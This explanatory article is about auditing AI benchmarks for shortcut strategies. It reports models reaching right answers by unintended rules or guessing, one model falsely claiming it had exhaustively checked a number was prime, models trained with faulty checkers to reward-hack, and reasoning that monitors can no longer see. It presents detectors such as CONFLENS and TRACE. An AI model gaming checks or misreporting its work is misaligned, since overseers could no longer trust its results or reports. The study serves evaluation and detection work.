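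A model can have nearly the same accuracy in two settings but give worse explanations in one of them. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), GPT-5.2 spotted falsified definitions 96.1% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 96.2% with it off. Its explanations were almost always correct with reasoning on, but some were faulty with it off.

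### The rules behind grid puzzles

Beger and colleagues applied this test to ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". The puzzles resemble those in ARC, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, but are easier. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the text version, the digits 0 to 9 stand for the colours.

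The models had to give both the finished grid and the rule in plain English. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An *intended* rule uses the concept the puzzle is about, an *unintended* rule fits the examples in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the examples. To check the sorting, four people independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

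In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule, while o3 gave an incorrect one. Gemini gave an unintended rule, which was to sort the shapes by size and then colour code, then remove the first two.

Gemini's rule can fit the examples and still fail. For example, in a grid of four equal-sized shapes with colour codes 1, 3, 4 and 2 from top to bottom, the intended rule removes the top and bottom shapes, 1 and 2. Gemini's rule removes the same two because they have the lowest codes. If the codes are 3, 1, 2 and 4 instead, the intended rule still removes the top and bottom shapes, now 3 and 4, but Gemini's rule removes the middle two, 1 and 2. The grids differ only in colour, but the first is an agreement item and the second is a conflict item.

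Gemini got the real puzzle wrong, so accuracy alone would have exposed the error. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by code and choose the second smallest. This happened to give the right answer, so checking accuracy would have missed the error.

The table shows the results for the text version, with a moderate reasoning budget and access to Python. The last four columns group the correct grids by the rule given with each one.

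| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (shown images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

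Unintended rules also worked less well on new grids. Combining these figures with the paper's breakdown of wrong grids shows that o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but 55% when it stated an unintended one. For Gemini, the figures were 95% and 54%. Harder puzzles may explain part of this gap, since they could lead to both more unintended rules and more wrong grids.

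Some unintended rules are harder to catch. In one puzzle, the task was to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so adding them would not have revealed it.

Scores on such puzzles have risen a great deal since Beger and colleagues tested these models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC series. A model that scores this high can rarely be using rules that fail on nearly half of new grids, but it could still be using rules like Claude's, which give the right answer as long as the test grids share the same coincidence.

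### Images and the comparison with people

When the models saw the puzzles as images, accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. The o3 model produced the correct grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids and 23.5% of the rules right, and Claude got 6.9% and 14.4%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

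In the text version, o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of the puzzles, well below its accuracy of 75.6%. From text to images, its accuracy fell by 46 points, but the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule fell by only 17. Someone who looked only at accuracy would therefore greatly overestimate o3's trouble reasoning about images.

The comparison with people is less certain. The human rules came from an earlier study, which collected them only for correct grids, and about 19% of them were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding that 19% raises the share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of the excluded rules were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could be well above 9%.

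People also saw the puzzles as images, while the models in the main comparison read them as digits. People given digits might use them as the models did, but nobody has tested this. Comparing people with o3's results on images removes most of this difference. When o3 worked from images, 30% of its 140 correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, so reading the puzzles as digits can't be the whole explanation. But o3 still had to write its answers in digits, and the puzzles it solved from images may not be typical.

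### Shortcuts in science and mathematics

In mathematics and science, many methods can be valid, so an auditor can't simply compare a solution with one intended rule. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, define *solution hacking* as reaching the right answer while replacing an essential step with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a way of using the target ability. They ask three questions about each solution:

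1. Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is there to test?
2. Does it bypass the target ability, or is it just a different way of using it?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can be acceptable in one solution and a shortcut in another. Ren and colleagues compare two chemistry solutions that both test candidate compounds. In the first, the model used the data to derive an equation linking the mass of the metal to the mass of the rest of the salt. It then tried iron, checked every condition, and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. In the second, the model recalled thallium sulfate from memory and checked only that it is 81% thallium by mass. The answer was right, but the model did not calculate the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).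 Those two short calculations would have excluded both compounds and made the argument much stronger.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers use *derivation-adjusted accuracy*:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = (answers that are both right and properly derived) / (all answers)

GPT-5.5 had an ordinary accuracy of 48.1% and a derivation-adjusted accuracy, which excludes right answers that came from shortcuts, of 38.0%. The 10.1-point difference is 21% of its right answers. Across 11 models, the share of right answers that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

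The adjustment changed the ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest ordinary accuracy, followed by Kimi-K3 at 46.9%. After the adjustment, Kimi-K3 ranked first at 41.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from fifth to second at 40.4%, and GPT-5.5 fell to third.

Shortcuts were much more common on harder problems. They appeared in 2.2% of solutions to textbook and easy mathematics problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, which the definition of solution hacking excludes, so they don't show how much of a benchmark score came from shortcuts.

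Part of the rise also comes from the choice of models. The researchers used only strong models for the easy problems but included weaker ones, such as GPT-4.1, for the others. With only the newest model of each family, the rise was smaller but still large, from 2.2% to 16.1% and then 26.3%.

Factors other than difficulty also affect the rate, which was 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, and 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula, but they don't treat the explanation as established. The type of shortcut also varied by subject. In physics, 66% of shortcuts involved guessing a formula, while in chemistry, 60% involved guessing the answer, usually by recalling a compound and checking it against the data.

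### Six consecutive primes

One of the paper's main examples of a shortcut is open to dispute. The problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and reasoned that the primes must be close to it. It checked which odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 were prime, then multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one gave the right product.

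Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the model used a numerical search instead of the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. The model showed it could estimate a root, test whether numbers are prime and multiply them. If the benchmark is meant to measure the ability to derive results in number theory, the answer is weak evidence of that ability. The researchers also object that the model verified only that its candidate matched the product.

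But in this problem, matching the product is enough to prove the answer. Every whole number greater than 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. Once the model found six primes with the right product, no other set could be correct.

The search was also mathematically sound. The sixth root of the product must lie between the smallest and largest of the six primes, because the product would be too small if all six were below the root and too large if all six were above it. That leaves five possible runs, with one to five primes below the root. Primes of this size are about 12 apart on average, so the search is short. The method works for any product of six consecutive primes, which would satisfy Millière and Rathkopf's requirement that a method be general.

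This solution does well on the paper's third question, because the reasoning establishes the answer. The paper's guidelines also allow testing candidates if that is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. The case for calling the solution a shortcut therefore depends on what the problem's writer wanted to test, and Ren and colleagues don't say what derivation was intended. Without such a statement, an auditor should count the solution as properly derived.

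Another of their examples is a much clearer shortcut. A model had to find a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and has 16 as its tenth term. It guessed that the nth term is n times the golden ratio (about 1.618), rounded down. The guess fits those terms, but so does any multiplier from 1.6 to 1.66. The terms therefore don't determine the answer, unlike the product of the primes.

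### How reliable are automatic judges?

Reading thousands of solutions by hand takes too long, so Ren and colleagues built an automatic judge and compared it with 21 experts with PhDs, who labeled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry as shortcuts or clean. The judge combines votes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, which are given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer.

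The automatic judge flagged 63 of the 103 shortcuts that the experts had identified, a recall of 61%. It also flagged 32 of the 190 solutions that the experts considered clean, so about a third of its flags were wrong by the experts' standard. Overall, its verdicts matched the experts' 75% of the time, only 10 percentage points above the 65% that a judge would get by never flagging anything. In chemistry, its verdicts matched 65% of the time, slightly below the 67% for never flagging anything.

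Judges often miss shortcuts because they don't redo the work. In one solution, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An early version of the judge accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that it was 23² × 1867. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a similar failure in logic problems. One solution derived "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves.

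Checking each step for errors doesn't reliably detect shortcuts, because a search can reach the correct answer without a wrong step. Ren and colleagues tested such a checker on solutions with correct answers. It passed 15% of the shortcuts and flagged 53% of the clean solutions for minor errors.

The share of solutions flagged also depends on the judge. On a shared set of 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each flagged about 26%. To avoid favouritism, no model judges its own solutions. Two of the three votes are normally enough to flag a solution, but when one of the judges wrote it, both of the others have to agree. This makes the judges' own solutions harder to flag than those of other models, and it may have helped Gemini reach second place in the adjusted ranking.

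An auditor can use a sample of expert labels to correct a judge's total:

estimated share = (share flagged × share of flagged solutions that experts call shortcuts) + (share not flagged × share of unflagged solutions that experts call shortcuts)

For example, the first version of the judge flagged about 13% of the physics solutions from the three strongest models. The experts confirmed 53.6% of its flags in physics and called 16.7% of the unflagged solutions shortcuts. The estimated share of shortcuts is therefore 0.13 × 0.536 + 0.87 × 0.167, or about 22%. The judge missed about two-thirds of these estimated shortcuts.

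Ren and colleagues conclude that all their figures for shortcuts are lower bounds. The correction supports this for each subject's average but doesn't guarantee it for every model. The expert labels are also uncertain, because only one expert labelled each solution and then reviewed the label, so it is unclear how often two experts would have agreed.

Giving the judge more information may help. *Solver to System* (2026) tested whether models could explain what was wrong with faulty simulation code. The judge received a working version of the code and a human-written note on the expected symptom, which together indicated what a good explanation should cover. Its verdicts generally matched an expert's on 20 cases, but it found incorrect claims in 6 of 10 explanations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the expert found them in 4. Twenty cases are too few to estimate the judge's error rate precisely.

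An auditor can also test a judge on examples with planted errors. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model writes a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, and the judge has to classify the reasoning as right or wrong. A judge that often misses such errors is not reliable enough to grade real solutions.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tested prompts that forbid shortcuts and let the model decline to answer. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the strictest prompt reduced ordinary accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. Derivation-adjusted accuracy fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. The models declined to answer 27.3% of the time, whereas they never declined under the normal prompt.

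The researchers conclude that much of the lost score had come from shortcuts. On these figures, right answers reached by shortcuts fell from 9.4% of all answers to 2.1%, which accounts for 7.3 of the 13.3 points lost. The other 6 points came from a drop in properly derived answers, so the instruction also stopped models from solving problems they could otherwise have solved without shortcuts.

A milder instruction preserved accuracy better. It allowed a search if that was the intended method, provided that the model justified why the search was complete. Across about 1,000 solutions in the three subjects, ordinary accuracy fell from 41.5% to 39.8%, while derivation-adjusted accuracy barely changed, from 34.7% to 35.1%. The strictest instruction reduced ordinary accuracy to 33.3% and derivation-adjusted accuracy to 31.3%.

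A model that takes a shortcut may still have the target ability. On competition mathematics, telling models to prove that their answer was the only possible one raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models could apparently derive some answers they would otherwise have guessed or searched for. Ren and colleagues found no such improvement on the hardest problems and infer that the models had little hidden ability there. That is plausible, but some models may have declined problems they could have solved. An auditor should therefore run the test with and without the instruction and report how often the model declined.

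### Does the stated reasoning show the real strategy?

Judging a model's method from its stated rule or written solution assumes that the model followed what it wrote. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the model's stated rule. In the text version, 98% of o3's grids did, compared with 94.5% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's.

This is good evidence that the rules and the grids are connected, but it doesn't prove the rules produced the grids. If an intended and an unintended rule lead to the same grid, we can't tell from a match which one the model used. Wrong grids are more informative, because a model that writes down an odd rule and then makes exactly the mistake that rule predicts was probably following it. The traces from multiple-choice tests given without the question have the same limitation. If another model can predict the chosen option from the trace, that shows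 only that the trace fits the answer.

In a small invariance test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", which shouldn't affect the solution. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65%. The drop is some independent evidence that the model used the numerical order of the colour codes, as many of the stated rules did. But the symbols may also have been harder to read, and the researchers had not classified GPT-5.2's rules.

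A stated rule also describes only one attempt. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, each model stated intended rules about equally often in each run, but its rule fell into the same class all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles. An auditor can therefore use the rules to estimate how often a model relies on unintended patterns, but not to predict how it will solve a particular puzzle.

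Reasoning that describes a shortcut is stronger evidence of how a model reached its answer than reasoning that looks like a proper derivation. One model that Ren and colleagues studied wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed". Another had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope, got stuck, recalled that it was a parabola and added, "I've seen this." A model is unlikely to make up such admissions. A neat derivation is less conclusive, because a model could recall the answer and then write an argument for it. The false claim about checking a prime shows that a model can describe work it didn't do.

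The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. As models improve, their written solutions may therefore leave out more of the work that produced the answer.

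An auditor can still use a stated strategy to decide what to test next. For example, the auditor can use Gemini's rule about colour codes to predict which shapes it will remove when only the colours in a grid are changed. If Gemini's answers change as predicted, the auditor has evidence that it uses the rule, and that evidence doesn't depend on Gemini's description of its own method.

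## Looking for proxies inside the model

Some models write no reasoning, and others leave out the steps that produced their answers. An auditor who can run the model directly, which usually requires public weights, can examine its internal computations instead. For every token a language model reads, each layer computes a list of numbers called *activations*. The auditor can record these numbers, or change them and see whether the answer changes.

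Recording activations can reveal that a proxy is present, but not that the model uses it. An auditor who suspects that a model compares mixtures by counting shared molecules could train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts this count from the activations. If the probe works on new pairs of mixtures, the activations contain the count or something closely related to it. To show that the model uses this information to produce its answer, the auditor has to remove or alter the information and check whether the answer changes.

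### A proxy can be present but unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network trained to count shapes in pictures. The network divides each picture into patches and takes its answer from a separate summary token. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from a patch containing a shape. But replacing that patch's activations with those from a picture with a different count, a technique called *activation patching*, did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet the same replacement changed the answer.

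Language models can show the same mismatch. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, a 2026 study of four models, reports that a simple method could often recover a concept's broader category from the activations of Qwen3 14B. But altering the activations along the directions the method found had only a weak effect on the model's predictions.

A probe can also rely on a proxy. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting the specific word. In the smell example, longer lists of molecules have more chances to overlap, so a probe for shared molecules might partly detect list length. Testing the probe on lists of equal length would let the auditor check for this.

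In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that predicts whether Gemma 2 9B will answer "True" or "False" to a factual statement when told to answer wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

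The gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. They had also selected the shared features partly because the output was sensitive to them, which gave those features an advantage. The changes did not make the model more truthful either. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. An auditor who removes a suspected proxy should therefore check that the new answers are the ones expected without it, because damage to the model can also change answers.

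### When the model settles on its answer

If a proxy reveals the answer, a model may settle on it before writing the reasoning that supposedly leads to it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, built a detector called CONFLENS on this idea. It cuts the reasoning off after each step, inserts the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, and measures how certain the model is about what comes next.

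The measure is the Distributional Answer Commitment Score (DACS). It uses the probability p that the model assigns to each possible next token:

DACS = sum of p × ln(p) over all possible tokens

The score is the negative of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the model gives four tokens a probability of 25% each, the score is −1.39. If it gives one token 97% and three others 1% each, the score is −0.17. Complete certainty gives 0. CONFLENS plots the score against the share of the reasoning completed and takes the area under the curve, so a model that settles early gets a higher result. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answer.

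But DACS covers only the first token of the answer. If the answer is a list, that token may be a bracket regardless of what the list contains, so the score can be high before the model has computed the contents. CONFLENS worked less well on code than on mathematics, which the researchers attribute to code's longer answers.

To test it, they gave three small models three kinds of shortcut. For the first, they used prompts saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, which was correct. For the second, they trained models on problems that gave the answer away without saying so, for example as the problem's index number. For the third, they trained models with a faulty checker, which in mathematics also accepted any number divisible by 5. They labelled a response as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or faulty checker but failed without it.

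One published response to a hinted problem reaches the false equation 17/6 = 3/7, describes the two sides as approximately equal, and gives the answer 60 without mentioning the hint. GPT-4o often missed such cases when it was given only the written reasoning.

The main competing method was TRACE, from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). TRACE also cuts the reasoning short, but it measures how often the early answers would earn the reward. This requires a checker to score the answers and, in the comparison, several sampled answers at each cutoff. The table gives each detector's AUROC for ranking shortcut responses above honest ones, averaged over the three models.

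| Shortcut | CONFLENS, mathematics | TRACE, mathematics | CONFLENS, code | TRACE, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Unannounced answer, after training | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Faulty checker, after training | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The paper reports an improvement of over 4.3% in F1, which here measures how well the detector's flags match the labelled shortcuts. Averaged over the three models, CONFLENS leads TRACE by 1.5 points in mathematics and 7.1 in code. It was also about 15 times faster. But both detectors were weakest on hints in the prompt. Of the three cases, this was the only one in which nobody had trained the model to exploit the shortcut, and it is the closest to auditing a finished model.

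The labels are imperfect too. A model that solves a problem half the time will be right with a hint and wrong without it in 25% of paired attempts, so those attempts will be labelled as shortcuts even if it ignores the hint. A model that copies the hint but could have solved the problem anyway will not be labelled as taking a shortcut. The researchers used labelled examples to choose the score above which CONFLENS flags a response, and an auditor looking for an unknown proxy won't have such examples. TRACE takes its threshold from the model before its reward training, so an auditor would need access to that version.

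Asking the model how confident it was did not reliably reveal shortcuts. Models often reported less confidence when taking a shortcut, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they were hiding what they could do. A simpler explanation is that the low ratings may have been accurate, because the prompts told the model to judge whether the partial reasoning was sound, and reasoning written around a copied answer often isn't.

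A model may also settle on an answer early because the problem is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. For 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions, the probe gave the same answer at least 90% probability at every step. On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, certainty grew gradually. The researchers suggest that the results differ because most MMLU questions require recall, which is a legitimate way to answer many of them.

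On MMLU, the probe could also read the final answer earlier in larger models than in smaller ones. CONFLENS might therefore flag a stronger model more often because it has learned more. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging questions in their mathematics tests, so a benchmark with many easy questions would probably produce more false alarms.

A better test is to compare the same item with and without the suspected proxy and see which answer the model reaches. In the smell benchmark, the auditor could give the model pairs that smell alike but share no molecules, and force an answer before any reasoning. Early certainty about "Strongly Dissimilar" would support the counting explanation, provided the model doesn't give that answer to everything, while early certainty about the correct category would count against that explanation.

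### Which tasks look alike inside the model

Activations can also show which items a model groups together, without a probe for any particular proxy. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) did this with ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new grid puzzles, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. A program builds each puzzle from a layout, a selector that picks certain objects, and an action that changes them. In one "Inside and Outside" puzzle, the selector picks the objects inside a rectangle and the action recolours them green.

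The researchers recorded each model's activations after it read three worked examples. They then calculated how often two puzzles with the same label had more similar activations than two with different labels (chance is 50%). In Qwen3.5-27B, this figure peaked at 73.4% for actions such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. In the same layer, it was 64.5% for the named concept, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for the selector.

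Puzzles with the same action may look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only puzzles with similar layouts, colours and other visual features. The figure for actions fell only to 71.6%. Visual features alone gave about 60%, so they don't explain most of the grouping.

Grouping puzzles by action is not in itself a shortcut, because a solver has to know what to do to the objects. But in an "Inside and Outside" puzzle, the concept lies mainly in choosing the right objects, and the selector had the weakest effect on the grouping. The model may still have used the selector, since a small part of the activations can determine which objects it changes while hardly affecting how similar two puzzles' activations are overall. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational, and they propose shifting a puzzle's activations towards another group, for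 example from removal to recolouring, to see whether the model then performs the other action.

The test answers also give some behavioural evidence, because each puzzle has ten test inputs that follow the same rule. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open-weight models tested, solved 63.5% of all inputs and at least one input in 93.2% of puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. This pattern could come from rules that fit the examples by coincidence and work on only some grids, or from careless use of the right rules. A model that knew every rule and had a 90% chance of completing each grid correctly would solve all ten inputs in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of puzzles.

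Results from a small network that the researchers trained from scratch give some support to the first explanation. The network solved all ten test inputs in 2% of puzzles after training on three examples per puzzle, and in 58.3% after training on 24. More examples rule out more coincidental rules, but they also give the network more practice.

### Tracing and editing the parts behind an answer

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to trace how language models do simple arithmetic. They gave Llama 3 8B a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activation with its value from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probabilities of the two answers shifted, the component mattered. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

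Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns and called the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Switching off all the neurons for one pattern showed that they helped to produce the answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and usually fell more on problems that fitted the pattern than on others.

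Whether this is a proxy strategy is less clear, because rough rules can combine into an exact method. If some neurons favour numbers from 150 to 159 and others favour numbers ending in 8, only 158 satisfies both. The model combined the rules imperfectly, and on problems it got wrong, the neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer. The researchers also relied on patterns that people had recognised and defined, so they could have missed a structure that doesn't look like a familiar rule.

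*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) later found more structure, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. Altering the units group changed only the units digit. The paper concludes that models do more than apply heuristics. The heuristic and digit-group accounts may be compatible, since each group could contain many simple rules. The helix described earlier may be another part of the same process. Auditors still need to know whether the model's method works on new problems.

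Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used internal evidence to remove a proxy. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender alone was enough to label every training example correctly. They found the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's decisions, read examples of text that activated each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. They set those 55 to zero, a method they call SHIFT.

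The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The first two columns below show how often the classifier's output matched the person's profession and how often it matched their gender. The last two can be calculated from the first two, because a correct answer matches both labels on an agreement item and only the profession on a conflict item.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Right on agreement items | Right on conflict items |
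|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |

Removing the features lowered the score by about 7 points on agreement items and raised it by 60 on conflict items. This is strong evidence that the features had driven the original answers, and the researchers found them without using conflict items. But the researchers had planted the gender cue themselves, so they had a good idea of what might be irrelevant. An auditor facing an unknown proxy in a much larger model would find the features harder to judge.

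*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned this experiment into a score for feature-finding methods. The score is the accuracy gained by removing features, divided by the accuracy gained by training on balanced data instead. Marks and colleagues' result before retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 86%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the profession test with CircuitLasso, which needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a common benchmark for methods that locate the components behind a model's behaviour.

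### Planting a shortcut to test the detector

The profession classifier was a good test because the researchers knew which shortcut it had learned. An auditor can check any detector the same way, by training a model on data with a known shortcut, confirming that the model uses the shortcut, and seeing whether the detector finds it.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) planted shortcuts in models that use chain of continuous thought. These models feed their activations back in as intermediate steps instead of writing the steps out, so there is no written reasoning to read. In one experiment, the researchers added a passage to each training question that gave plenty of information related to the right answer without stating it. The model trained this way scored nearly 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost 0%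 when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

They also trained a model on multiple-choice questions where option C was correct about 75% of the time. On a test with correct answers spread evenly across the options, the model chose C in about 70% of its mistakes, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original data. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, so the change would have been hard to detect from the score alone.

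The study's pairs of models are suitable for testing a separate detector, though the study did not test one. A good detector should flag the model trained with the shortcut and pass the other one. The study can't show that continuous thought makes shortcuts more likely, because it included no ordinary reasoning model trained on the same altered data.

Another of their experiments shows how a detector might look in the wrong place. When they swapped the continuous steps between questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy hardly changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%. Swapping written reasoning lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. The continuous steps apparently had little influence on the answers, so finding a proxy in them would reveal little about what the model used. But the researchers ran this test on models without planted shortcuts, so an auditor should repeat it on models that have them.

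Planted shortcuts are also easier to find than many natural ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that detection was harder early in training, when models had only begun to exploit the hints. An auditor should therefore plant shortcuts of several strengths. For the smell task, the auditor could train separate copies of a model on pairs where the number of shared molecules gives the right answer 60%, 80% or 100% of the time.

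The auditor also needs to count false alarms. Suppose a detector finds 80% of shortcut responses and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half of the responses in the planted test are shortcuts, 89% of its flags will be right. If only 5% of the responses on a real benchmark are shortcuts, that figure drops to 30%, so the auditor will need to confirm each flag by changing the item or the activations.

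## Repairing the benchmark and reporting the result

Once an auditor confirms that a proxy affects the scores, the benchmark's designers can split the data differently, or rewrite or remove items. The model's developers can also change how they train it. Each remedy blocks some proxies and leaves others, and most make the benchmark narrower or more expensive.

### Splitting the data by source, structure or date

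A random split puts the same coincidences in the training and test data, so designers can instead use a grouped split, which keeps related items on the same side. For example, they can group molecules by author, laboratory or scaffold (the central ring framework). They can also train on older data and test on newer data.

A grouped split blocks only the proxy that defines the groups. Blevins and Quigley split their molecules by scaffold, yet their model could still recognise authors from structure. They recommend also reporting results on splits that keep authors or laboratories apart. They ask dataset builders to record each item's source because these splits require it.

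Splitting by author is hard because papers have several authors. If Chen published with Diaz, and Diaz with Evans, the designers must put all three on the same side of the split or discard a paper. The drop in score after the split can also overstate how much the model relied on recognising authors. If only one laboratory studies a certain protein, moving its work to the test side removes every training example for that protein, which may lower the score regardless of authorship.

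No split of the benchmark controls what a general-purpose language model read during its original training. A split by date can still help if the test items are newer than that training data.

Designers can also break down results by how similar the test items are to the training data. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for their model SciReasoner in *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning*. One of its tasks is to predict where in the cell a protein is found. Proteins with similar sequences are often found in the same place, so copying the answer from the most similar known protein is an effective proxy. The researchers did this with BLAST, a standard search tool, to get a proxy-only baseline.

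On all test proteins, SciReasoner scored an Fmax (the highest F1 score at any confidence cut-off) of 0.58, and BLAST scored 0.49. On proteins at most 30% identical to any training protein, BLAST fell to 0.34 but SciReasoner fell only to 0.55. ESM2, a protein language model, scored 0.42 on these proteins. Copying from close relatives therefore can't explain most of SciReasoner's score on this task.

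On the other two kinds of protein annotation, SciReasoner's overall scores were within 0.01 of a competitor's. Tang and colleagues also excluded from its additional pretraining any protein more than 30% identical to one in the test set. But they started from a general Qwen model, and the exclusion did not cover Qwen's training data.

### Rewriting items, and checking the rewrites

The most direct way to repair the test set is to add conflict items. For the smell benchmark, designers could choose mixture pairs so that the number of shared molecules has the same distribution in all four similarity categories. Counting shared molecules would then score no better than guessing. This may require new human data, because the existing studies may not contain enough suitable pairs. A balanced test also no longer shows how often the proxy works in practice, so designers should report results for agreement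 and conflict items separately.

Designers of multiple-choice tests can make all the options the same kind of thing, although new options can introduce new faults. In the earlier example, the car engine would no longer stand out if the other options were also machines.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks multiple-choice items for three faults. To find copies online, the tool searches the web for the question and its answer, and a language model judges whether the results contain the item. To find shortcuts, it gives three language models only the options and has them choose an answer and guess the question. It flags the item if they choose correctly but their guesses don't match the real question. To find writing errors, it has language models apply 19 rules from education research, such as having one right answer and plausible wrong ones.

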